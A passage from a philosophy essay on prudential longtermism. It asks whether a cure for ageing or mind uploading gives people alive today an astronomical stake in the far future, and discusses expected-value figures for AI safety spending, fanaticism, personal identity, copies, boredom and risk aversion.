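If ageing were cured but accident rates stayed at today's level, the stakes for people alive today would be about 1/650 of the restricted estimate. Lives of a million years would match it, since roughly the same number of people would be on Earth for roughly the same length of time. But this comparison overstates the stakes for people alive today, because Greaves and MacAskill's figures already take probabilities into account, while the rows for living people assume that the cure works and reaches everyone. If the cure had a 10% chance, everyone alive would need about nine million years each to match even the restricted estimate.

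No single life could match the main estimate. The last ordinary stars will burn out in roughly ten trillion years, and each person alive today would need about 900 copies running for that whole period to match the estimate. Those copies would use the same stars that total utilitarians expect future generations to use. The stakes for the living can approach the longtermists' totals only if living people and their copies take up a large share of the future.

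The difference in totals affects what people should do with their money. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that bednets against malaria save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent 1% of such catastrophes. On those assumptions, $100 spent on AI safety does as much good as saving 100 lives on the restricted estimate, or a trillion on the main one. If only the 8.2 billion people alive today count, the same $100 saves about 0.008 lives, a third as many as bednets.

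Longer lives don't reverse that result. A child whom a bednet saves from malaria could also live for 1,400 years, so a cure for ageing multiplies the benefit of bednets as well as AI safety. Gustafsson and Kosonen similarly conclude that prudential longtermism makes it more pressing to avoid early deaths. A higher estimate of the risk from AI could reverse the result. Greaves and MacAskill call their own 0.1% estimate highly conservative and cite a survey of 352 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5%. At 5%, the $100 would save about 0.4 living people, 16 times as many as bednets. Someone who counts only the living therefore needs a roughly accurate risk estimate to choose between the two, while a total utilitarian could be wrong about the risk by a factor of a thousand and still put AI safety first.

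Some person-affecting views don't add up life-years. On one of them, people should choose the option that minimises the strongest complaint anyone could have against it. Gustafsson and Kosonen point out that the strongest complaints would come from people for whom prudential longtermism is true, since they stand to lose the most. A few such people would be enough to settle the choice, however small the total number of life-years at stake. Gustafsson and Kosonen acknowledge that their case may be weaker on views that give great weight to animals, because very long lives are much less plausible for animals than for humans.

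Greaves and MacAskill offer people with person-affecting views another route to longtermism, which does not depend on anyone alive today living longer. They accept that such views tend not to treat extinction as bad in itself. But a huge population might exist whether or not a misaligned AI or a dictator took permanent control, and present choices could affect how well those people live. This argument works for "wide" person-affecting views, which pair up the people in two possible futures and compare their well-being even if they are different people. It does not work for a present-person view, on which the far future matters only if people alive today could live long enough to reach it.

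### Small chances of enormous lives

The weak version does not depend on tiny probabilities, since people buy insurance against events much less likely than 8%. The strong version can depend on them, because Gustafsson and Kosonen claim that a small chance of uploading is enough. Someone who gives uploading one chance in a million, and thinks it would provide a trillion years of life across all copies, gains a million expected years, compared with the 50 they could otherwise expect.

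Philosophers call this kind of reasoning fanatical when it leads people to give up any benefit, even a certain one, for a tiny chance of a vast enough one. Greaves and MacAskill imagine a choice between saving a thousand lives for sure and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many lives in expectation, but it will almost certainly save no one. They think reliance on such gambles is one of the most plausible reasons the argument for longtermism might fail. The same worry applies to a single life. Few people would give up 49 of their remaining 50 years for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a quintillion years.

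Gustafsson and Kosonen answer that anyone who departs from expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, is vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that each look worthwhile but together leave the person worse off. Suppose, for example, that Anna ignores any chance below 1 in 1,500. She holds a ticket that gives her a 1-in-1,000 chance of a million extra years if a coin lands heads.

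1. Before the coin flip, her overall chance is 1 in 2,000, so she ignores it. For a dollar, she agrees to swap her 1-in-1,000 chance for a free dinner if the coin lands heads.
2. The coin lands heads. The chance she gave up is now 1 in 1,000, which she doesn't ignore, so she returns the dinner and pays another dollar to get it back.

She now has what she started with, minus two dollars. If the coin had landed tails, she would have lost one dollar and gained nothing. A careful person could foresee the second trade and refuse the first, or make a plan and stick to it. Defenders of the argument therefore have to show that foresight and planning don't prevent these losses. Even if they succeed, some people will worry less about a cunning trader than about staking their lives on one chance in a trillion.

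Greaves and MacAskill cite a different reply, which Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas developed. Someone with 50 years of life for certain is offered a 99.9% chance of ten times as many years, and then further trades that each multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each trade looks excellent, but after about 30,000 of them the chance of getting anything is about one in ten trillion. Anyone who wants to avoid that outcome has to refuse a trade at some point, turning down ten times as many years because of a tiny drop in probability. Beckstead and Thomas call this "timid" and show that it leads to extreme caution in some other cases. So people who reject fanaticism also end up with implausible commitments. Greaves and MacAskill think research on the alternatives is at too early a stage to settle the question.

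They add that the probabilities may not be small enough for the worry to apply. Cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet. On their figures, $1 billion spent on AI safety has at least a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. This reply is weaker for individuals. If $10 billion bought that same 1-in-100,000 chance, a donor who gave $10,000 would change the odds by one in 100 billion. Someone concerned about their own future can sometimes change their odds by much more. They can do little to bring the cure forward, but a smoker who quits may greatly improve their chance of being alive when it comes.

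### The prudential Doomsday argument

Another objection is that being young is evidence against a very long life. It adapts the Doomsday argument, according to which each of us should reason as if drawn at random from all the people who will ever live. If humanity were going to settle the galaxy, nearly everyone would live later than we do, and it would be surprising to find ourselves this early, so we should think a huge future population less likely.

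Gustafsson and Kosonen apply the same reasoning to a single life. Suppose you treat your present moment of experience as a random sample from all the moments you will ever have. If you were going to live for a million years, you would be much older than you are now in nearly all of those moments. Finding yourself at 30 should therefore make you doubt that you will live that long.

If the argument is sound, it greatly weakens the case that the stakes for people alive today are large. Suppose a 30-year-old starts out believing they have a 10% chance of living to 1,400 and a 90% chance of living to 80. A random moment from the shorter life is 17.5 times as likely to fall in the person's current year, so the chance of the longer life drops from 10% to about 0.6%. If the long life were a million years instead, its chance would drop to about one in 110,000. In both cases, the long life adds only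 about nine expected years, because its probability falls as fast as its length increases. For extremely long lives, the threshold for the weak version would rise to nearly 40%, and the strong version would require near certainty.

Bostrom replied in 2002 that the sample should include everyone's moments of experience, not only your own. An ordinary case supports him. Suppose 1% of five-year-olds die at seven and the rest live to 80. A five-year-old who sampled only from her own life would raise her estimate of her chance of dying at seven from 1% to about 10%. If every five-year-old reasoned this way, they would all be too pessimistic, because only 1% of them die at seven. Including everyone's moments removes the error because long lives contain more moments than short ones, which cancels the effect of finding yourself at an early one.

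Gustafsson and Kosonen object that this works only if you already know how long people live on average. The five-year-old knows that, but nobody knows it when the question is whether medicine will end ageing, because a cure might lengthen almost everyone's life at once. In that case, it would again be surprising to find yourself in a world where everyone is still under 120.

Gustafsson and Kosonen also consider a principle that people use against the original Doomsday argument, on which your existence is evidence for hypotheses with more observers. The equivalent principle here would favour hypotheses with more moments of experience. That would help answer the argument if a cure for ageing added to the world's total moments, but not if a few long-lived people replaced many later generations, because the principle treats 80 people who each live a thousand years the same as a thousand people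 who each live 80. They offer no other answer, though someone who denies that their present moment is a random sample of anything doesn't need one.

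## Would the person alive thousands of years from now be you in the way that matters?

The calculations so far count every year of a long life equally. Many philosophers would dispute that someone aged 30 has as much reason to care about the year 7000 as about next summer. Whoever is living in your body by then may share none of your memories, plans or affections, and the leading accounts of what matters in survival have very different implications for a life of 5,000 years.

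### Memories, plans and character

John Locke suggested that memory makes someone the same person over time. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, objected that he couldn't remember putting on his shirt that morning, though he was certainly the person who had put it on. He kept Locke's idea but added links besides memory, such as carrying out an old intention or keeping a belief, a desire or a trait of character. He also counted indirect connections, made through chains of these links.

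A person at one time is psychologically connected to a person at another time if there are direct links of these kinds between them. Connectedness comes in degrees and weakens with time. Most adults remember a good deal of yesterday but little of any particular day twenty years ago. Connectedness is strong if the number of direct links over any day is at least half the number that hold over a day in the life of nearly every actual person. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. A 5,000-year-old who had always forgotten things at the ordinary human pace would have been strongly connected from each day to the next. They would therefore be fully continuous with the person they were at 30, perhaps without a single direct link to that person.

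Parfit considered connectedness the more important relation. His earlier article *Personal Identity* (1971) describes beings whose bodies last for ever but whose memories, ambitions and traits don't. They could call themselves immortal, but Parfit thought they would do better to use "I" only for the parts of their lives most closely linked to the present, and to attribute anything further back to an earlier self. He added that we could think of our own lives in the same way. Someone warned that they will be the one to regret a foolish choice could then reply, "Not even one of my future selves. Just a descendant self."

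David Lewis, whose theory of persons resembles Parfit's, went further and made direct psychological links necessary. *Is connectedness necessary to what matters in survival?* (2001) describes a consequence Lewis accepted, that a body that outlives its psychological links comes to embody a different person. His example was Methuselah, who lives for 969 years but keeps no link that spans more than about 137 years. Lewis counted each 137-year stretch as a person, so Methuselah's body holds many overlapping persons.

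If Lewis is right and our memories work like Methuselah's, a cure for ageing could give people alive today at most 137 more years. Only 37 of those would fall after the next century, so even the weak version of prudential longtermism would fail. The person in your body in the year 7000 would be someone who does not exist today, so a present-person view would ignore them, as it ignores the unborn people below the dam.

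Lewis also wanted to keep the common-sense belief that identity is what matters. Parfit replied in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters* that identity and psychological links can't both be what matters, because identity is all or nothing and the links vary in strength even within ordinary lives. He conceded that saving for old age is no less in your self-interest when the links weaken, because every part of your life counts equally toward your self-interest. But he doubted that self-interest should be central to accounts of rational choice. He argued that it cannot be irrational to care less about your distant future because less of what you are now will survive into it.

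The philosopher Jeff McMahan uses the term "time-relative interest" for what a person has reason to want now, for their own sake. This interest weights each future benefit by how strongly the person now is related to the person who will receive it. A 5,000-year life as a whole could therefore be enormously in your interest, even though you have little time-relative interest today in most of it. Anyone adding up the interests of people alive today has to decide which kind to count.

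Parfit's view may also weaken the reason for counting only the living. According to *Why It Does Not Matter What Matters* (Steuwer, 2020), Parfit thought his view should lead us to deny the importance of the separateness of persons, the idea that a gain to one person does not simply make up for a loss to another. If the line between you and other people matters less than it seems to, the line between people who exist and people who don't yet may also matter less.

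### The same brain, or the same stream of consciousness

Some philosophers, including Thomas Nagel and Peter Unger, hold that physical continuity is what matters. On the version Parfit set out, a person survives as long as enough of their brain continues to exist to be the brain of a living person, so they could survive even complete memory loss.

Neuron loss might mean that a person alive thousands of years from now is not you. At the rate of loss Efimov and colleagues estimated, a person would have 9% of their original neurons after 1,000 years and about one in 165,000 after 5,000. Doctors would have to replace nearly all of them. Parfit compared the body to a wooden ship that carpenters repair in harbour for fifty years, until none of the original planks remain. It is still the same ship. Slow repairs to a brain that never stops working would likewise preserve physical continuity, so someone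 with mostly new neurons could still be you in the way that matters.

Faster replacement is harder to judge. Parfit imagined surgeons replacing 1%, 50%, or 99% of someone's cells with exact duplicates in one operation. If physical continuity is what matters, the person survives the smallest operation but not a complete replacement. Yet no experiment could find the percentage at which they die, since every patient would wake up believing they were the same person. Parfit concluded that, on the physical view, the question of whether the patient survives has no answer in the middle cases.

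Barry Dainton and others think continuity of consciousness is what matters instead. Gustafsson and Kosonen describe phenomenal continuity as an overlapping chain of experiences, each flowing into the next as notes do when you listen to a tune. They allow it to continue across dreamless sleep. On this view, too, a 5,000-year-old could have forgotten everything about your life and still be you in the way that matters, provided their experiences belong to the same stream as yours.

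Uploading reverses some of these results. Parfit described a machine that scans a traveller on Earth, destroying the brain and body as it records the state of every cell, and then builds an exact replica on Mars out of new matter. He argued that this is about as good as ordinary survival, whether or not the replica is strictly the same person. He compared it to an artificial eye that reliably gives a blind person the experiences natural eyes would have given, which would be just as good as seeing even if we refused to call it that.

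For an upload to be as good, the computer program would also have to be conscious. If it were not, and if well-being consists in experience, the upload would have no well-being. People who think the same brain is necessary will regard scanning as death even if the program is conscious. Dainton suggests that a stream of consciousness would continue if surgeons gradually replaced the parts of a brain with silicon parts that do the same job. It is less clear that the stream would continue through a scan followed by a copy.

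| What matters | 5,000 years in a biological body | An upload |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological continuity, all or nothing | Full value | Full value, if conscious and if the unusual cause is acceptable |
| Direct psychological links only | Little value once the links have gone | The same |
| Same living brain | Full value, if doctors replace neurons slowly | None |
| Same stream of consciousness | Full value | Full value after gradual replacement, doubtful after a scan |

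If cryonic freezing preserved the brain but destroyed its memories, revival would count as survival on the physical view but not on the psychological one.

*The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* argues that people who hope to upload rely on two incompatible beliefs. They think uploading is possible because they take a person to be a pattern of psychological or physical features. But they want it because they care about surviving, which makes sense only if identity is a further fact beyond any such pattern. Gustafsson and Kosonen would deny that a further fact is needed, since they think the pattern itself can give you reason to care. Parfit's view fits their position less well, because in 1971 he expected that people who gave up the further fact would fear distant death less, and he saw this as a gain. People who react as he hoped would see less at stake in living to 5,000.

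### The arithmetic of fading

The psychological continuity discussed so far is all or nothing. Gustafsson and Kosonen consider a version that comes in degrees, which they call the multiplicative view. If *w* is the share of one year's psychology that carries over to the next, then a year *n* years away counts for *wⁿ* of its full value to you now. With *w* at 0.99, next year counts for 99% of its full value and the year after for 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%. If several chains connect two times, the strongest one determines the weight.

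The sum of all these weights is finite. An endless life in which every year is equally good is worth

*w* + *w*² + *w*³ + … = *w*/(1 − *w*)

years to you now. With *w* at 0.99 that is 99 years, and with *w* at 0.9 it is nine. The year 5,000 years from now still has some weight, which fits McMahan's claim that if what matters holds to some extent at each step, it holds to some extent across them all. But at *w* = 0.99 that weight is about one part in 10²².

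The years after the next century count for *w*¹⁰⁰/(1 − *w*¹⁰⁰) times as much as those within it. For that ratio to reach the strong version's 10,000, *w* has to be at least 99.9999%, even if nobody ever dies. A person with that *w* would lose only about 0.5% of their present psychology in 5,000 years. The weak version requires a *w* above about 99.4% for the 30-year-old American in the earlier calculation, assuming the therapy were certain to work. At 99%, the years after the next century would be worth 28 years to that person, and the next century would be worth 59.

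Fading also lowers the risk from AI that a person could reasonably accept. If the choice is between launching superintelligence now and never, someone who cares only about expected years could accept a catastrophe probability of up to about 97%, given Bostrom's life expectancies of 1,400 years with superintelligence and 40 without it (yearly hazards of 1/1,400 and 1/40). With a yearly hazard of *m*, each further year counts for *s* = *w*(1 − *m*) times as much as the one before, and the whole future is worth *s*/(1 − *s*).

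| *w* | Endless life | Hazard of 1/40 | Hazard of 1/1,400 | Highest acceptable catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no limit | 39 years | 1,399 years | 97% |
| 0.999 | 999 years | 37 years | 583 years | 94% |
| 0.99 | 99 years | 28 years | 92 years | 70% |
| 0.95 | 19 years | 13 years | 19 years | 33% |
| 0.9 | 9 years | 7 years | 9 years | 20% |

(The top row is a year short of Bostrom's figures because the sum leaves out the year in which the person dies.)

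The lower rows make the gamble look too favorable. They assume a constant hazard of 1/40, or a 2.5% chance of dying next year, which is far more than a healthy young adult faces, and early deaths matter most when the future's value fades quickly. For someone certain to live exactly 40 more years, the highest acceptable probability would be about 65% at *w* = 0.99 and under 1% at *w* = 0.9. The second figure is so low because a person who changes that fast would get nearly everything they could want from the future within those 40 years.

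Nobody has measured *w*, and the right number depends on how much weight to give memories compared with character, values or skills. People's ordinary concern for their old age provides a weak check. At *w* = 0.9, a 20-year-old would have only 0.5% as much reason to care about being comfortable at 70 as about being comfortable now, which would make almost all pension saving foolish. At 0.99 the figure is 60%, which fits most people's concern better, though Parfit would not call a 20-year-old irrational for caring much less.

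The formula assumes that each year's person remembers only the year before, and Gustafsson and Kosonen adopt this to keep the calculation simple. They defend it with an argument about incentives. The person living in a given year wants their successor to remember them, but need not care whether the successor also remembers everyone earlier. An upload might therefore delete old memories to make room for useful knowledge. (Uploads that accept evidential decision theory, on which people should choose the acts that would be the best news, might keep them, because deleting them would be evidence that later selves will do the same.)

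The result changes a lot if some psychological links never fade. Each later year gets the weight of the strongest chain of links to it, and a single direct link counts as a chain. So someone who permanently kept a tenth of their present psychology would have at least a tenth of a full stake in every later year, and a 1,400-year life would be worth at least 140 years even if *w* were low. A first language, a close friendship or a few vivid childhood memories might last that long in someone who wanted to keep them, and uploads could store them with few resources.

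Discounting for lost links differs from pure time discounting, which gives later years less weight simply because they are later. Gustafsson and Kosonen give the example of someone who knows on Monday that they will lose many memories on Thursday. On Monday, that person may care a lot about Wednesday, but on Wednesday they may care much less about Friday, though the gap is two days each time.

### Could better years make up for the fading?

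Gustafsson and Kosonen suggest that technology might keep raising well-being, which could offset the falling weights. To offset them indefinitely at *w* = 0.99, well-being would have to grow by just over 1% a year. After 1,000 years, each year would have to be about 23,000 times as good as a year now, and well-being would have to keep growing. If there is any limit to how good a year can be, the sum converges again.

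A single lasting improvement in the quality of life could still make the weak version true. If *w* is 0.99 and nobody dies, the years after the next century have a total weight of 36, and those within it 63. The later years would count for more in total if they were about 1.8 times as good as the earlier ones, which is not far-fetched for people with perfect health and no need to work. The strong version would need them to be about 17,000 times as good. At *w* = 0.9, even the weak version would need them to be about 38,000 times as good.

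### Copies

Copying is another way to overcome fading. Gustafsson (2019) notes that the relations usually proposed to explain why a person persists, whether psychological, physical or phenomenal, can in principle branch, so that one person today stands in the same relation to two later people.

Parfit had used a case of this kind, from David Wiggins, to argue that survival doesn't require identity. Surgeons divide a man's brain and transplant each half into a new body, and both patients wake with his character and apparent memories. People have survived with half their brains destroyed, so he would survive if only one transplant worked. Parfit asked, "How could a double success be a failure?" The man can't be identical with two different people, but Parfit argued that his relation to each of them contains everything that matters in ordinary survival. Parfit compared regarding the operation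 as death to refusing a drug that doubles your lifespan, except that the extra years run at the same time.

Lewis described the same situation as two people who share a body until the split. In his *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"* (1983), he distinguished a weak desire that at least one of them survive from a strong desire that both survive. He applied this distinction to a system of survival insurance from a novel, in which technicians record a customer's mind from time to time and play the latest recording into a new body after a fatal accident. The insurance satisfies only the weak desire, and Lewis thought that anyone content with it must mainly have that desire.

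Bostrom's uploads with regular backups would work like this insurance. But Gustafsson and Kosonen point out that if what matters runs only forwards in time, a copy made from an old scan continues the person who was scanned, not the person who lived on afterwards. Someone who dies ten months after their last backup gets nothing from the restored copy, although their earlier self does. More frequent scans would shorten this gap but not eliminate it.

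Suppose an upload could have either one copy that runs for four years or two that run for three years each, all equally happy. On what Gustafsson and Kosonen call the prudential total view, you add up the well-being of every future person to whom you stand in the relation that matters, weighted by the strength of that relation. On the prudential average view, you treat a split as a lottery with an equal chance of becoming each copy. The table leaves out fading and includes a third option, A+, with a four-year copy and a one-year copy.

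| Option | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Total view | Average view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 years | none | 4 | 4 |
| A+ | 4 years | 1 year | 5 | 2.5 |
| B | 3 years | 3 years | 6 | 3 |

The argument for the total view adapts Parfit's mere-addition paradox from population ethics. In A, you have one copy, who lives for four years. A+ adds a second copy, who enjoys one good year. The first copy still gives you everything it did before, so A+ should be at least as good as A. B shortens the first copy's life by one year and lengthens the second's by two, so that each lives for three years. This looks like an improvement on A+. If B is better than A+, and A+ is at least as good as A, then B is better than A.

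Someone who prefers the average view has to deny that A+ is at least as good as A, and so claim that a happy extra copy makes things worse for you. More strangely, the average view implies that it can be better for you to add one copy whose life is bad than two whose lives are good. For example, if you start with one copy with a well-being of 13, adding two copies with a well-being of 1 gives an average of 5, while adding a single copy with a well-being of −1 gives an average of 6.

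The total view has its own problem, because the same steps lead to what Gustafsson and Kosonen call the prudential repugnant conclusion. For any number of copies with wonderful lives, some larger number with lives barely worth living would be better for you. In a second version, a trillion copies who each kept a thousandth of your psychology would count for as much as a billion who kept all of it. Gustafsson and Kosonen accept these conclusions, and they find similar ones about a single long life less troubling than Parfit's original, which concerns whole populations. But a person choosing for themselves can reasonably ask whether they want a future full of near-strangers. Refusing that future means rejecting a step in the mere-addition argument that looks harmless.

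Copying can outweigh even rapid fading. The total would keep growing if the number of copies doubled in less than 69 years at *w* = 0.99, or in less than about seven years at *w* = 0.9. Limited computers would eventually stop this growth, but it may not need to last forever. If an upload ran for a century and then split into a billion copies, the later years would be worth about 26,000 times as much as the first century even at *w* = 0.9, which is enough for the strong version. Gustafsson and Kosonen add that copies on different planets would protect a person against a disaster on one of them.

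These copies would compete for computing power with one another and with other people's copies. Gustafsson and Kosonen suggest that the copies could merge by combining their memories, so that their interests overlapped. Parfit had imagined beings who fuse every autumn and divide every spring. In one of his examples, someone who hates red hair and votes Labour fuses with someone who loves red hair and votes Conservative to become a floating voter who is indifferent to red hair. If everyone merged like this, the interests of each person alive today would extend to almost everyone in the far future, and a view that counts only the living would be hard to tell apart from one that counts everybody.

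### Who can keep the argument?

People who think identity is what matters, and that it survives total forgetting, can keep the weak version unchanged. So can people who care about having the same brain or the same stream of consciousness, as long as doctors replace neurons slowly enough. Those who insist on the same living brain must give up uploading, the main route to the strong version. But a stream of consciousness might still branch. Gustafsson and Kosonen imagine surgeons dividing a brain and completing each half with a replica of the other half, so that both patients continue the original stream.

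The strong version applies to people who accept psychological continuity, think that computers can be conscious, and add up well-being across copies. Someone who accepts the average view gains nothing from having more copies, and would need almost perfect retention or enormous improvements in well-being for the stakes to be astronomical.

People who care only about direct links have to give up both versions unless they expect some links to last for many centuries. They can still want a cure. With *w* at 0.99, a cure makes the future about three times as valuable to them, and a large risk could still be worth taking, though the stakes would no longer be astronomical.

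Few people are sure which account is right, and Gustafsson and Kosonen recommend maximising expected prudential value across the accounts a person finds credible, which heavily favours the long life. Someone who is 90% confident that *w* is 0.9, and gives the remaining 10% to undiminished continuity, would value the future at about 148 years with the cure and 10 without it. The highest acceptable catastrophe probability would be 93%, close to the original 97%, because most of the expected value comes from the small credence in undiminished continuity, the view with the largest stakes. The calculation is reasonable only if a year counts the same on both accounts, which is plausible here since they nearly agree about next year. Gustafsson and Kosonen acknowledge that the total and average views of copying share no such unit, so a person torn between those two can't use this method to decide.

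## Is the thousandth year of life worth as much as the fiftieth?

Someone might accept that the person in their body in the year 7000 will be them in the way that matters, and still doubt that so many extra years would do them much good. Philosophers and economists have given several reasons to value distant years less, apart from fading psychological links. A very long life might become boring, or a life might be complete after about seventy years. Each extra year might also be worth less than the one before, and people might care less about things further in the future.

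### What death takes away

Deprivationism is the view that death is bad for the person who dies because it takes away good things they would otherwise have had. Deprivationists have to answer Epicurus, who argued that death is nothing to us because the dead have no awareness and nothing can harm a person without it. Mosakas (2025), in *Life Extension and the Badness of Death*, accepts that being dead has no bad features for the dead person, but holds that death can still be bad by comparison if going on living would have been good.

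Deprivationists can say that dying at 20 is worse than dying at 70 because it takes away fifty more years. If things could harm you only while you existed, dying at 20 would be no worse. The philosopher Shelly Kagan objected that, on the deprivationist view, a life gets worse as it shortens from ninety years to fifty, to one year, to one second, yet never existing at all is fine. Mosakas answers that shortening a life makes someone worse off, whereas nobody is worse off for never having existed. People with person-affecting views usually hold this about potential people too, so deprivationism suits them well.

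On this view, deaths today are much worse if a cure for ageing is coming. An American who dies at 30 loses about 50 years, and one who dies at 80 loses about ten. If rejuvenation were about to give everyone 1,400 more years, both would lose 1,400. The younger person's death would be 28 times as bad as it is now, and the older person's 140 times. The loss depends on how long the person would otherwise have lived, so nobody loses a thousand years by dying when no cure is coming. If the 30-year-old had a 10% chance of getting the cure, their expected loss would be about 185 years.

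These figures count the years lost to a death, so they measure how bad the death is only if the later years would have been as good as the earlier ones.

### Would a very long life become boring?

Bernard Williams gave the best-known argument that the thousandth year would not be worth as much as the fiftieth, in "The Makropulos Case" (1973). He took the title from a play about Elina Makropulos, who takes an elixir at 42 and stays that age for 300 years. She has become bored and cold because everything that could happen to a woman of her character has already happened to her. She finally refuses the elixir and dies.

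Williams distinguished desires that are conditional on being alive, such as most people's desire for dinner tonight, from categorical desires, which give a person a reason to stay alive. Wanting to finish a book or see one's children grow up can be categorical. Williams argued that anyone who lived long enough would run out of categorical desires. If their character stayed the same, they would eventually tire of everything that suited it. If their character changed enough to give them new desires, it would be unclear why the person they are now should want that future. The second possibility raises the problem of fading psychological links again, but people who think gradual change preserves what matters can accept such a change. For them, the argument depends on whether someone whose character stayed the same would run out of categorical desires.

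The philosopher John Martin Fischer denied this in 1994. According to the philosophy blog Against Professional Philosophy (2020), he distinguished self-exhausting pleasures from repeatable ones. Someone who runs a marathon to prove that they can may have no reason to run another. But people can enjoy good meals indefinitely if they leave time between them. Williams seems to have assumed that every pleasure would eventually exhaust itself.

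Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014), in *Immortality and Boredom*, add that people also want things for others. A parent who is tired of chocolate chip cookies may still want their child to enjoy one. Such desires last as long as there are people to care about, and in a world without ageing those people would live longer too.

Some categorical desires may have no natural end. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) gives the example of a scientist who wants to know how the universe works, and it is hard to picture her ever learning everything. Another suggestion is that people could forget having satisfied a desire and then satisfy it again. But forgetting enough to make old pleasures new also weakens the links to the person who first enjoyed them. That is a problem for anyone who thinks memories and plans are what matter in survival, though not for someone who cares only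 about keeping the same brain.

The philosopher Larry Temkin has a more personal doubt. He has listened to his favourite music, mostly rock from the late 1960s and early 1970s, so often that it no longer gives him much pleasure, and he thinks an extremely long life might go the same way. Gustafsson and Kosonen reply, "Try some new music." Their joke has a point, because other people keep making music, so a person can tire of favourite records without running out of good ones. The reply is less convincing for someone who, like Elina, can no longer be excited by anything new.

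Temkin (2008), in *Is Living Longer Living Better?*, concludes that we should favour living well over living longer, and a world that keeps producing new people over one in which the same people live forever. The second preference has no weight on a present-person view.

Kass asked whether professional tennis players would enjoy playing 25% more games. Mosakas points out that the extra games only have to be better than nothing, not as exciting as the early ones, and a player who is tired of tennis can take up something else. Kass also thought that people need a deadline to take life seriously, but people who had stopped ageing would still face death from other causes.

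Han and de Magalhães cite studies in which many centenarians report being satisfied with life and interested in it. Those who struggle do so because of poor health, failing cognition or a shrinking social circle, rather than a lack of things to do. This is decent evidence about a hundredth year but very weak evidence about a thousandth. De Magalhães also has a financial interest in the subject as chief scientific officer of a longevity company. Independently of these studies, they argue that people who became bored could stop taking the therapy, whereas people who died without it could not change their minds.

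The effect of boredom on the stakes depends mostly on when it sets in. Gustafsson and Kosonen note that if life inevitably became neutral in the far future, ending ageing would make no difference to anyone's well-being then. But suppose a 30-year-old American would enjoy the next 300 years and find every later year neither good nor bad. At Bostrom's death rate, a cure would give them about 270 good years, about 170 of them more than a century from now. The weak version of prudential longtermism would still hold if the chance of getting the cure were above about 39%, whereas the threshold would be about 4% if boredom never came. Boredom would eliminate the far-future stakes only if it set in within a hundred years.

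Even boring years might be worth something. Thomas Nagel held that experience is good in itself, apart from what it contains, and on that view a dull century is better than none. Mosakas disagrees because he thinks a life with no good in it is no better for a person than not existing.

### Is a life complete at seventy?

According to what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, it is bad to die before about seventy, but living much longer does not make a person significantly better off. On this view, their life is already complete, so they gain little from extra years even if they enjoy every one.

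The full cup view sounds similar to the "fair innings" view in health ethics, which Bostrom traces to the philosopher John Harris and the health economist Alan Williams. On the fair innings view, people who die before a normal lifespan have missed out on their fair share of years, so doctors should give them priority when treatment is scarce. If people normally lived to 500, the fair share would presumably rise to 500. The fair innings view is about who should be treated first and leaves open how good the later years are. Someone can think a 20-year-old should get the last dose of a drug before an 80-year-old and also think the 80-year-old would gain a great deal from it. The full cup view denies that the 80-year-old would gain a great deal, so only the full cup view reduces the stakes.

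The philosopher Douglas MacLean argues in *Longevity* (2024) that living longer will not add value to the lives of most people who reach a reasonable age. He also sees no reason to prefer a society in which fewer people live longer to one with the same total amount of life spread over more people. On a present-person view, there is a reason to prefer the first society, because its members may already be alive.

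Bostrom replies that the full cup view confuses age with the illnesses, pain, loneliness and dependence that now often come with it. Many people understandably don't want much more of old age in those conditions. Rejuvenation would remove most of these problems, and he sees no reason why a healthy person with healthy friends should stop benefiting from life at seventy. The philosopher Alexandre Erler adds that many people reach old age feeling that they wasted part of their lives. Someone who discovers their real passion or leaves an unhappy marriage in their late sixties does not have a full cup at seventy.

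Bostrom also cites a 1998 study in which researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year they would give up for excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most. The people who made decisions on the patients' behalf expected them to give up more. When asked again a year later, the surviving patients were willing to give up even less.

The study is good evidence against putting the limit at seventy, since most of these patients valued another year highly even in hospital. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that poor health is what makes old age unattractive. Someone who would trade twelve months in their current state for no fewer than eleven months of excellent health values a month of excellent health at most about 9% more than a month in their current state. The patients seem to have wanted to live whatever their condition, while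 other people thought their lives were worth much less. The question concerned a single year, so the answers don't show how much the patients would have valued a hundred.

Surveys of the public give mixed results. When the Pew Research Center asked American adults in 2013 whether they would want medical treatments that let them live to at least 120, 56% said no and 38% said yes. The median ideal lifespan was 90, about a decade longer than US life expectancy at the time. In a 2016 paper, Donner and colleagues reported that most of the 1,000 Americans they surveyed would like to live to 120 or longer if they were sure to stay mentally and physically healthy. The promise of health probably explains much of the difference, which supports Bostrom's reply. Neither result is much evidence about living a thousand years, because respondents had no experience of anything like it.

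If years after seventy had no value, a healthy 30-year-old would have no stake in the far future. On a milder version of the full cup view, each year after seventy might count for a tenth of an earlier one. The 40 years before seventy would then be worth 40 full years and the next 1,360 would be worth 136, so most of the value of a very long life would still come after seventy.

### Why people refuse the coin flip

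Bostrom thinks few people would accept a coin flip that doubles their remaining lifespan on heads and kills them immediately on tails, even with $10,000 or an extra year of life added to the prize. If every year counted the same, the flip would be exactly fair without the bonus and worth taking with it.

Economists describe this reluctance with a curve that flattens as the number of years rises. The standard curve has constant relative risk aversion. A life of *x* more years has the value

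*u*(*x*) = *x*^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ),

where γ is the curvature. At γ = 0, every year counts equally, and a higher γ makes later years count for less. "Constant relative" means that only proportions matter, so someone who turns down the coin flip with 40 years left would also turn it down with 400 left.

Bostrom takes his main value of γ, 0.26, from health economics, where estimates run from about 0.15 to 0.35. At 0.26, 40 years have a value of about 20.7 and 1,400 years a value of about 288, so the longer life is worth about 14 times as much, although it is 35 times as long. The table gives results for higher curvatures, with the thousandth and fiftieth years counted from today.

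| Curvature γ | Value of the thousandth year compared with the fiftieth | Value of 1,400 years compared with 40 | Share of the value of 1,400 years that comes after the next century | Highest acceptable catastrophe probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 35 times | 93% | 97% |
| 0.26 | 46% | 14 times | 86% | 93% |
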